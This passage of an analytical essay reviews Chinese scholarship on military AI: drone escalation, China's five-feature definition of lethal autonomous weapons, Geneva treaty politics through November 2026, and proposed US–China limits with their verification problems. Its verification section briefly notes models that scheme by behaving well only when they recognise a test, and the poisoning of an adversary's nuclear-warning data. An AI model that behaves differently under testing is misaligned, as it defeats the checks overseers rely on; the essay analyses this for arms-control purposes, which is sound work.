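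Whether this makes war less likely overall depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each is to start a war. Ten incidents a year with a 1 percent chance each of starting a war carry a total risk of just under 10 percent, as do two incidents with a 5 percent chance each. According to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, officers in one survey were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. If shootdowns became five times as common, each would have to be less than a fifth as likely to start a war for the overall risk to fall. Alnajar's main criticism is that Lin-Greenberg never makes this calculation.

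The book's war games involved only 28 mid-career professionals. Its systematic case studies stop in May 2022, so they miss most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities. That campaign is a reason not to assume that drone warfare stays mild, but it took place in a war that had already begun, so it provides little evidence about whether a lost drone could start one.

The opposing studies have less evidence. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American naval research organisation CNA, expresses concern that unmanned systems could raise the risk of escalation at sea. The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, describes a CNA report making that case as largely conceptual and lacking real examples.

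Lin-Greenberg is probably right about the collision itself, but Qi and Zhu are right to worry about what happens ten minutes later, when the shore battery is watching a destroyer with hundreds of sailors aboard. Restraint after the loss of a machine is little reassurance once a machine's mistake has put people in danger, and CNAS thinks encounters between crewed and unmanned craft are at least as likely as those between two unmanned craft.

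### Would better information prevent the mistake?

AI can also help prevent such a crisis. Qi accepts that AI-assisted war games may stabilise relations by showing leaders where their choices could lead. In the example, software could compare the two tracks and show that each vessel had turned to avoid the other. A system trained on encounters between unmanned vessels might have avoided the collision.

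But each navy would hold only its own records and would have reason to doubt the other's. Better sensors also reveal movements more readily than motives. They could correctly show that the destroyer's radar was on and the drones were armed, but not necessarily why. In 2020, American officials had to tell Beijing what they intended because satellites couldn't show it.

Faster analysis could give the watch officer more time to think, or it could let the destroyer fire sooner. The experts in the Chinese–European talks wanted officials to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages and leave room for human judgement. Waiting five minutes carries little risk when only a drone has been lost, but it is much riskier for a captain who thinks the shore battery is about to fire, because the first salvo may decide the battle. The pause would therefore be most useful right after the collision,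 before the armed drones take off.

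## Do they want autonomous weapons banned?

Qi and Zhu both fear machines that act before officers have time to think. One remedy would be to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and China officially supports a ban. But its proposed ban covers so few weapons that a government could accept it and give up almost nothing. Chinese scholars who have studied the negotiations doubt that states will agree on anything much stricter.

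### The five features

In 2018 China gave the CCW a list of five features that define LAWS. In a later working paper, China (2022) applied the list only to "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
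- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities further than people expected.

China wrote that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" clearly carry serious humanitarian risks. States could prohibit them by treaty, as they did with blinding lasers. Even a highly autonomous weapon is "acceptable" if it always stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use respects the laws of war. China wants states to regulate acceptable weapons, with each government choosing its own measures.

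The ban clearly covers one of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no features. Three examples show what this means in practice. The first is a ship's gun such as the American Phalanx, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while the crew watches. The second is a drone that dives on any radar matching its stored list and has no radio link after launch. The third is a hypothetical swarm of small drones that kills every person it detects inside a marked area and can't be recalled.

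| Feature | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting drone | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes, after launch | Yes, after launch |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | Yes |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| **Banned under China's list?** | No | No | No |
| **"Acceptable" in China's terms?** | Yes, if the crew uses it lawfully | No | No |

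Even the swarm falls outside the ban, because its software doesn't learn in the field. Its makers could still collect data from each mission, retrain the software at base and load the new version overnight, so the drones would get better at killing every day.

Other features are also hard to apply. An officer nearly always tells a weapon roughly where to go, so a government could argue that no weapon performs its whole task without human control. China doesn't explain whether a drone still counts as stoppable if the enemy has jammed the link used to stop it. It did acknowledge that autonomy and learning need more specific criteria.

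The ban would largely repeat existing law, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Few commanders would want the weapon the ban would cover, since a machine that kills regardless of target, can't be stopped and changes in unexpected ways is also a danger to its owner.

The two categories also leave a gap. The radar-hunting drone isn't "unacceptable", because it neither kills at random nor learns, but it isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. China didn't propose limiting states to "acceptable" weapons, which would have ruled out both the drone and the swarm. It wrote that the features of unacceptable weapons "include but [are] not limited to" the five, which could mean either that states may add new grounds for a ban or that a weapon must meet still more conditions before they ban it.

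Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a different ban, on any autonomous weapon that targets people or that people can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Under his proposal, the swarm would be illegal, the ship's gun would be legal, and the drone's status would depend on whether its operators could predict what it would hit.

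### Why so narrow?

China argues that much of the technology behind LAWS also has civilian uses, so a wider discussion would cause more disagreement and make it harder to reach any result. It also argues that autonomy that plays no part in killing, as in a reconnaissance drone, creates no humanitarian problem, and that a general ban might weaken legitimate defence.

These are reasonable arguments against banning autonomy itself, but hardly anyone proposes that. China's reasons don't explain why the swarm, which is neither a reconnaissance drone nor a civilian product, should stay legal.

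China also asked the CCW's experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people. These distinctions would have been a better basis for a ban than the five features, because they separate the gun from the swarm and come close to Türk's line. But China offered them only to clarify the experts' discussions.

The best argument for a narrow ban is that strong military powers might sign it. The protocol on blinding lasers is a good precedent, but it also shows how much a narrow ban still allows. It prohibits lasers whose combat purpose is to blind people permanently, and armies can still use lasers for other purposes, including attacking satellites.

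### The politics of "human control"

That last observation comes from *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治*, a January 2023 CISS report on the coalitions that have formed around the idea of human control. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) drew on official documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations, and notes from six visits to meetings of the CCW's expert group. Zhu was then at Qiyuan Laboratory, and Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who teaches at Radboud University in the Netherlands, was also working on a University of Southern Denmark project on autonomous weapons.

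The expert group, founded in 2016, spent its early sessions repeatedly debating what "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" mean. According to Zhu and colleagues, the phrase "human control" helped the discussion progress because it was vague enough for every government to interpret in its own way. Researchers then began to suggest what control could consist of. In 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limiting what a weapon can do, restricting where soldiers may use it, and having people supervise it.

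The United States at first preferred to talk about "human judgement". In 2018 it argued that no single standard of "appropriate" judgement suits every weapon, and it cited Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system as examples of autonomy that helps people defend themselves. In 2021 it published a joint paper with Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. In March 2022 the five countries and South Korea proposed voluntary "good practices", including operator training and human oversight from design to use. These governments believe that fully autonomous weapons don't exist yet and that technological progress will reduce the remaining risks.

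The opposing coalition began in June 2021 with six countries: Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. They had lost patience with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states that struggled to agree on a common position. By December 2022 the coalition had thirteen members. They want a binding treaty that stops states from developing, trading, deploying or using lethal autonomous weapons, along with legal rules requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable.

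Zhu and colleagues attribute the split partly to differences in military research. Countries that can build these weapons expect to gain from them, and countries with ageing populations also hope to need fewer soldiers. Countries that can't build them have more reason to want restrictions on those that can.

Diplomatic resources matter too. Some poor countries sent one delegate or an intern to the expert meetings, or skipped sessions. Arguing about "appropriate" control is difficult without lawyers and engineers, and a plain demand for a ban is presumably easier to defend. Campaign groups also provide expertise, and some governments have made campaigners advisers to their delegations.

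Finally, the report points to a history of testing weapons on other people's land. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and in 2017 a Russian general praised the performance of more than 200 weapons Russia had tested in Syria. Palestinian delegates told the CCW they feared developed countries would test autonomous weapons abroad in the same way.

The nuclear example doesn't fit the coalition very well, since none of its thirteen members is a Pacific island state. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons for four decades, is a member and would have been a better example. The two interviews behind the report's remarks about poorer countries' priorities and resentments took place in April 2017, four years before the coalition existed, so they are weak evidence of why these governments joined.

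Wealth also explains less than it did. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand formally proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026. The last four are rich, but none produces arms on the American scale, so whether a country builds the weapons now explains its position better than whether it can afford diplomats.

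### Where China and its scholars stand

China belongs to neither coalition, and the CISS report barely discusses its position. The report's explanation implies that China would side with the United States, because China has a large defence industry and many diplomats. The five-feature list lets China avoid choosing, since it can join the thirteen in calling for a treaty while still protecting, as the United States does, nearly every weapon an army might want.

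Zhu and colleagues don't call for a total ban. They think states may eventually agree on a new protocol, but doubt that it would impose strict human control. They see the blinding-laser protocol as a limited victory for morality over power politics and warn against taking it as a sign that LAWS will be banned too. They advise putting ethics first, as China had proposed in its working paper six months earlier.

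They also doubt that human control would prevent accidents in a very fast war. They worry about rushed deployment and automation bias, and that software could mistake a dam or a hospital for a military site because the great powers have not agreed on targets that AI-enabled weapons must never hit. Merely requiring a person in the loop would do little to solve these problems.

In a 2020 article, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were also doubtful about a treaty. They described the obstacles, supported continued talks in the CCW, and advised China to prepare for those talks to fail. This advice is prudent for any single country, but if every government follows it, each will see the others preparing, and the talks will become more likely to fail.

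A deeper disagreement is about why autonomous weapons are bad. Some developing countries hold that nobody should give a machine the power to kill, however good it becomes. Jiang objects to language models in such weapons because they are still too unreliable. Better engineering could remove that objection, and the American-led group expects it to. Someone who shares only Jiang's worry has good reason to want tests and restrictions now, but much less reason to want a permanent ban.

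### Backing a ban while building the weapons

The ban China supports covers neither the radar-hunting drone nor the swarm, so China could build both without breaking its word. Outsiders can't easily check how autonomous the PLA's weapons are, but foreign critics who call China hypocritical for building autonomous weapons while supporting a ban are partly missing the point. A more useful question is which weapon China would have to give up under the ban.

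They could also ask about research. The thirteen want to prohibit development as well as use. China's working paper asks states only for "self-restraint" in research and development, which is weaker because nobody can show that a government has broken a promise of restraint that sets no limit. *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), on a Fudan website, reports that Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend in June 2026.

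One reply open to Chinese authors is that every country has legitimate security needs and that autonomy can make war less deadly by reducing casualties among soldiers and protecting civilians. China's diplomats say this in general terms. Ding and Jiang argue more bluntly that American ambitions force China to respond. This fairly describes how an arms race feels to the countries in it, but an American official could say the same about China, and if both sides accept the argument, neither will stop developing these weapons.

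The CISS report implies another reply, that the great powers behave much alike. It compares China's 2021 position paper, which calls for accountability and operator training, with NATO's AI strategy and a Pentagon plan for responsible AI. All three rely on soft ethical rules. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the United States openly resists a binding treaty while China says it wants one. People will naturally hold China to a higher standard on that point.

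In October 2025 the Chinese delegation told a UN committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) once conditions were ripe, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). According to the Chinese text, *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, states should first agree on what LAWS are, what features they have and which of them to regulate.

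It makes sense to define a weapon before banning it, but governments can agree on the definition while they negotiate the treaty, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. If governments in a forum that works by consensus must agree on a definition before negotiations begin, one that dislikes the idea of a treaty can block it by disputing the definition, without having to oppose the treaty itself.

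### The conference of November 2026

By September 2026 states had gone some way toward meeting China's condition. On 4 September the CCW's expert group finished three years of work by agreeing on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The Dutch chair explained them at a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of that meeting. The elements include a description of LAWS and a requirement for both human judgement and control, combining the terms that had divided the two coalitions.

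At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted the November conference to order negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions and wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

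In a brief statement, China welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention, and hoped that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. Britain also asked for a way forward with broad support. A consensus mandate needed Russia's agreement, so in practice China was asking for something much closer to Russia's position than to Austria's.

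Most countries wanted to go further. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states regarded the expert text as a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign behind that research group, told Newsweek that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. These figures come from campaigners, who have an interest in a high count.

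Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, ending in a draft protocol. The group of seven had wanted a draft a year earlier. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the weapons.

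The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal at first. The wording was then weakened step by step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening the main parts of the text were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". A draft for a "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon, but nobody seemed able to explain the term.

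Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions that night. The text first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning it still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three they had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

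The work will continue to 2028, and the instrument's legal status remains open. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also says that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, sees almost no value in the result. That seems slightly too harsh, because the expert group's previous mandate, from 2023, covered only "elements of an instrument", and states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But they still have to do it by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop the instrument from becoming binding.

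China's role that night is much less clear. The final bargaining took place behind closed doors, and Løvold's account doesn't mention China. China evidently didn't use its veto. Its September wording suggests it could accept a weak text, and its stated support for a binding instrument suggests it might have accepted a stronger one. Because Russia was already refusing the word "negotiate", China never had to show in public whether it would accept the word.

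Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. China has indicated that it wouldn't welcome that. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention's members that November, called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS. Governments faced a similar choice over landmines in the 1990s, when many thought the CCW's rules too weak and wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined it.

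## What limits do they propose, and could anyone check them?

Fu Ying had given up on keeping AI out of weapons long before the Geneva talks ended weakly. She told a forum at Tsinghua that "experts think" its weaponization is inevitable, and so "we need to find an appropriate governance path". According to Zheng's *South China Morning Post* report, *China-US relations*, Fu wanted an inclusive international committee to write norms for AI.

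Calling military AI "inevitable" is an overstatement if it means every use, since states banned blinding lasers even though they were feasible. But armies clearly won't give up AI altogether. Governments still have to decide which uses to rule out, and how each could tell whether the others were complying.

Fu later worried more about the rivalry between China and the United States. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, because many people saw no prospect of the two countries pooling their strengths, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*.

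### Three paths to a rule

Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues (2023) compared ways to limit military AI in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, a review for a Chinese science-policy journal. All of them worked at Tsinghua except Feng, who was at City University of Macau.

The first path is for the great powers to borrow from arms control. Some American authors favour unilateral restraint, as when the United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, partly because its nuclear forces already deterred a biological attack. The German scholars Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer suggest simultaneously pursuing a treaty, a non-binding code of conduct and a deal among the main powers on particular weapons. Armin Krishnan would allow defensive autonomous weapons but not offensive ones, using range, ammunition and degree of autonomy to tell them apart.

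On the second path, campaigners seek a complete ban on LAWS. Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, hoping to repeat the success of the campaign against landmines. Zhu, Feng and colleagues doubt that they can. People knew what a landmine was, and photographs of maimed civilians shamed governments. Autonomous weapons have no agreed definition and have caused no documented humanitarian disaster, and armies want them more than they wanted landmines.

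The third path is for engineers and companies to refuse to build dangerous systems. The review's main example is Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work for the Pentagon. But it also quotes Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who thought the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies all refused to work for the Pentagon. The reviewers expect nationalism and money to divide the engineers.

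They conclude that no path will dominate soon, because people with different convictions are pursuing all three at once and affecting one another. They have been right so far, but the forecast was fairly safe because they gave no date and didn't define dominance.

Their practical suggestions are more useful. They want governments to negotiate over specific situations, such as an AI weapon that attacks troops beside a dam and floods the people downstream. They also proposed that China and the United States agree not to hand nuclear command to AI, and Xi and Biden agreed to something similar twenty months later.

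A country could secretly corrupt an enemy's data, or label its own barracks as civilian buildings to fool targeting software. The review ends with the question of how anyone could verify compliance if an agreement banned these acts, which its four authors leave to other scholars and to policymakers.

### Jiang's list

Jiang's 2026 brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network contains the most concrete limits proposed in this literature. Several develop ideas from the 2025 article, in which Ding and Jiang asked Beijing and Washington to promise not to attack each other's nuclear AI systems, to test AI weapons strictly and to announce sensitive operations in advance. Jiang doesn't define violations, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the wording.

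| Proposal | What the two governments would do | What would count as a breach | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Reaffirm it, and compare what each means by it | A launch, or a standing arrangement for one, without the leadership's order | Hardly, before a launch |
| No attacks on AI in NC3 | Explore a promise not to poison its data or hack related systems | Altering data or code; spying alone is unclear | Only if defenders find the intrusion and trace it |
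| No nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms | Keep them out of disputed areas and hotspots, then extend the ban worldwide | Sending one into a listed area; later, arming one anywhere | The platform is visible, but the warhead usually isn't |
| Incident procedures | Agree how to handle emergencies involving unmanned equipment and spacecraft | Failing to report an accident or share records as agreed | Yes, almost at once |
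| New hotlines | Open channels that work even if an attack cuts power and communications | Ignoring a message, or sending a false one | Silence, yes; a lie, perhaps later |
| Fail-safe reviews | Examine their own nuclear safeguards and share what they can | Skipping a promised review or burying its findings | Only whether a government announces one |

Jiang says the human-control pledge should stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control. By that standard, an officer who fires without orders would break the pledge, but a leader could accept software's advice without question and still comply. Yet a year earlier, Ding and Jiang were worried about leaders depending on software.

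The existing Xi–Biden pledge does not cover AI in the rest of NC3, as RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, also points out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2025). Jiang therefore wants officials at all levels to explain what they mean by human control. Saalman found little official clarity about this in China, India or the United States.

Jiang would model accident investigations on the procedure of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Its investigators look for causes rather than assign blame, and the country where a crash happened normally leads. This would be hard to apply if two unmanned vessels collided near a reef that China claims, because the governments would first have to agree whose waters the collision happened in. ICAO's rules also don't bind military aircraft, so the two navies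 would need their own version.

The hotline Jiang mentions is CATALINK, a design by the Institute for Security and Technology in California for a link that would keep working when ordinary networks fail. Even a working link may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call.

*What is nuclear order?* (Jiang, 2026), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recommends fail-safe reviews where negotiations aren't feasible. In these reviews, a government examines its own protections against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear launches, so it needs nobody else's consent. The essay also calls for a summit of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the other nuclear-armed states invited.

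Jiang's brief also suggests that China could talk to Pakistan about AI and nuclear risk, and the United States could talk to India. Jiang wants joint work on popular culture too, since Americans have films about nuclear weapons, such as Netflix's *A House of Dynamite*, and China has made few.

Jiang admits that all this falls "far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances", but thinks doing nothing would be worse. That is a fair defence of the hotlines and reviews, which can help even if one side does them badly. The argument is weaker for the two bans, because a country that obeys a ban while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off.

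### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Nuclear inspectors have objects to count. They made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites.

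Ding and Jiang think this experience will be little help with AI, first because military software can be hidden in ordinary computing facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at a nuclear plant but would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes permitted computation from forbidden computation.

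Software also changes quickly, so an inspector's report may soon be out of date. If a treaty bans nuclear warheads on drones and a country secretly arms five of its 100 drones, inspectors who check ten at random have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one warhead. Four such visits raise the chance to 88 percent. If the treaty bans a targeting program instead, the country can delete it from all 100 drones before the inspectors land and reload it after they leave, so even checking every drone wouldn't help. The country could hide its warheads too, but it would need trucks, guards and somewhere to put them, and satellites might see the trucks.

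Even inspectors with full access might not understand what they found. A model's behaviour depends on its training data and the numerical settings that training produced, and reading those settings doesn't reveal what the model will do in a battle. Ding and Jiang want more international research on explaining AI, partly to reduce mutual suspicion. That would help an army understand its own systems, but a rival would still need the army's permission to inspect them.

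They also argue that AI systems can deceive inspectors, but they mistakenly attribute this to "robustness", a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A robust system isn't necessarily deceptive. Jiang's later concern about models that scheme supports the point better, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would defeat any inspection that consisted of testing.

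The last obstacle they raise is private development, which they think complicates both inspection and bargaining. Private ownership does add work, but it hasn't stopped international inspectors from visiting commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors look for a substance, so hidden software is a bigger problem than private ownership.

### A promise not to poison the other side's data

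Nearly all of these difficulties apply to Jiang's second proposal. Corrupting the data behind a warning system leaves no physical damage. If the system later misreads a radar track, its owners may not know whether an enemy interfered or the training was poor. An update might remove the corrupted data or add more. Some of the data may pass through a contractor's network, where the armed forces can't see who has had access.

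Even when defenders find an intruder, they may find it late. Jiang recounts that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security publicly said it had evidence of American attacks on the National Time Service Center dating back to 2022. The United States and China often accuse each other of such attacks.

The promise would also have to separate spying from sabotage. A hacker who can read a file in a command network can often change it too, and code left there might serve either purpose. Neither government is likely to give up spying on the other's nuclear forces. If the promise bans only sabotage, each side will keep finding intruders and have to guess whether they came to spy or to sabotage.

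Another difficulty, according to Jiang, is that parts of NC3 are widely scattered and also serve civilians or conventional forces. Jiang suggests that the two sides explore how to identify such sites and avoid them. But to protect a site this way, a government must tell its rival that the site matters.

India and Pakistan have managed something similar. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. But command links are easier to hide than reactors and fuel plants. China would be especially reluctant to hand over a list of its links, because it has traditionally "maintained low transparency to bolster its deterrence", as Jiang writes in the *Bulletin* essay. It has fewer weapons than the United States, so it relies more on its enemy's uncertainty.

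Several arms control treaties set an encouraging precedent by forbidding the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring, including spy satellites. But a country may not notice that its software has been poisoned, the way it usually would notice a blinded satellite.

Without verification, the promise would rest mostly on self-interest. Neither country gains from giving the other's warning system a false alarm, but a country planning a first strike would very much want to paralyse the other's command system. Jiang reports that China's experts have long worried about the American "left of launch" strategy of disabling missiles before they fire, by cyberattack among other means. So the promise would be more believable about false alarms, which both sides fear, than about disabling attacks, which worry China most.

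### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Jiang's third proposal is easier to check because it restricts physical platforms. It would first keep nuclear-armed unmanned platforms out of disputed areas and hotspots, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The ban would then be extended worldwide and eventually written into a treaty.

The treaty's wording needs work. Jiang starts with "unmanned platforms" but ends with "autonomous delivery vehicles", and a drone that a pilot flies from the ground is unmanned but not autonomous. A nuclear cruise missile has no crew and steers itself to its target, so a literal reader could think the treaty banned it. A workable definition might cover craft that can patrol without a target and return to base, which would include drones and exclude missiles.

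Finding the warhead is harder, because an American officer watching a Chinese drone over the Taiwan Strait can see its size and shape but probably not what is inside. Inspectors solved a similar problem under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat.

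Radiation detectors work only at close range, though, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors aboard its drones during a crisis. A country could also keep its drones unarmed for years, pass every inspection, and then load the warheads in a few hours.

The ban would therefore work better if it covered uncrewed craft that could carry nuclear weapons as well as those that do. Inspectors could look for special fittings, and satellite images could show nuclear storage beside drone bases. A bomber that can fly with or without a pilot would be harder to deal with, because outsiders can tell from a photograph whether an aircraft has a cockpit, but not whether the cockpit will be empty when the aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

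Jiang's worldwide stage would be much harder to negotiate than the first, which involves only China and the United States. It would also include Russia, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

### Su and Jia against the nuclear model

Jiang's list mostly adapts Cold War tools. Su and Jia, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University scholars who object to comparing AI with nuclear technology, think this habit misleads governments in two ways.

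The first is the "disruptive technology" error. People call both technologies disruptive because each stands out from the others of its time, but Su and Jia observe that this doesn't make them similar. In the same way, an ostrich is an unusual bird and a bat is an unusual mammal, but being unusual doesn't make them alike.

Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, whereas AI has grown through open sharing and its value depends on spreading to uses that nobody planned. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is. AI regulators and developers can't fully foresee what the dangers will be or where they will arise, a condition Su and Jia call "common ignorance".

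They think solar power is a better comparison for AI. Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970, argued that nuclear energy required a central authority, while solar suited looser, local control. They warn that treating AI like uranium would push it into secrecy, discourage open-source work and draw money away from whatever technology matters next.

Their second error is to treat today's rivalry as another Cold War. The American and Soviet blocs hardly traded, while China and the United States depend on each other's supply chains. Nuclear controls on materials and facilities worked fairly well because uranium and plutonium are scarce. AI also needs algorithms and data, which are easy to transfer.

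Su and Jia's example is an American rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. They think it ignored both the technology and the times, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but concede that this may not prove that China has broken the blockade. They also fear that an AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would remind poorer countries how the original shut out latecomers, and give them a reason to develop the technology quickly before they were shut out too.

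This is a good argument against an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in 2023. It is weaker against Jiang, who proposes no such agency and no limits on research or exports. A hotline or a rule about collisions concerns how armed forces behave near each other, whatever their equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their warships should behave at close quarters without needing to know how each other's ships worked.

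"Common ignorance" also describes AI in general better than AI in nuclear command, where the danger of tampering with a warning system is quite specific. Su and Jia's preferred models don't solve the verification problem. They suggest learning from food safety, but food companies admit inspectors because the law requires it, and no law requires an army to open its command system to a rival. Their own remedies are open policymaking, wider participation and calmer public communication, which would improve civilian regulation but wouldn't help one military learn anything about another.

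### What outsiders could check

Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the obstacles real but "frequently overstated". It argues that AI changes fast but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now would govern systems that keep changing "for years rather than months". It also sees AI's commercial origins as helpful, because its testing standards are partly public and diplomats can refer to them.

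Zhu, Feng and colleagues offer some support for the first point. Citing a 2019 American report, they describe a Pentagon process in which an application takes two weeks, but sharing the data takes six months and getting other departments' approval takes another six to twelve. That is slow enough for a treaty to keep up with new systems. But slow approval doesn't stop a country that cheats from changing a system already in service, and nobody can tell from a public testing standard whether a foreign army followed it.

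Features that outsiders can see would be easier to limit. Two of Krishnan's three tests for a defensive weapon, range and ammunition, are visible in the hardware, while autonomy is hidden in the software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Hickey's similar proposal to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. An autonomous gun that can't leave its ship would be a simple example.

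The same review describes Baker's 2023 argument that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Much of the research since then has followed this idea. Inspectors could visit data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how China and the United States could check each other, and assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

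Others are working on continuous checks. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew while training models, serving them to users and doing unrelated work. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as serving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, using a method that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine several methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

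This research is promising for a treaty on training very large models, but none of Jiang's proposals limits training. A drone carries its own small computer and may never connect to a data centre. A chip running a targeting program would probably look much like one sorting holiday photographs, because both run a model that has already been trained.

Experience with other weapons also shows the risk of relying on procedures that exist only on paper. No government has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to demand a surprise inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and states have violated it.

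Yang's *Machine warfare is coming* reports that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, suggested a different kind of limit in a lecture at Tsinghua, a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. Scientists could probably agree on tests for some of these thresholds. But each military would have to run the tests on its own secret systems, so other countries would have to either trust the reported results or get access to the systems.

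Engineers might eventually build verification into the weapons themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that could show a rival that a military system was following agreed rules. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn arms-control commitments into rules that a device can check, and either side could switch off its devices at any time. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by switching off its own. In a crisis, though, the threat of retaliation would do little to deter a government preparing to attack, and a government that switched off its devices only to hide its launchers could appear to be preparing an attack.

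## What have they worked out with American experts?

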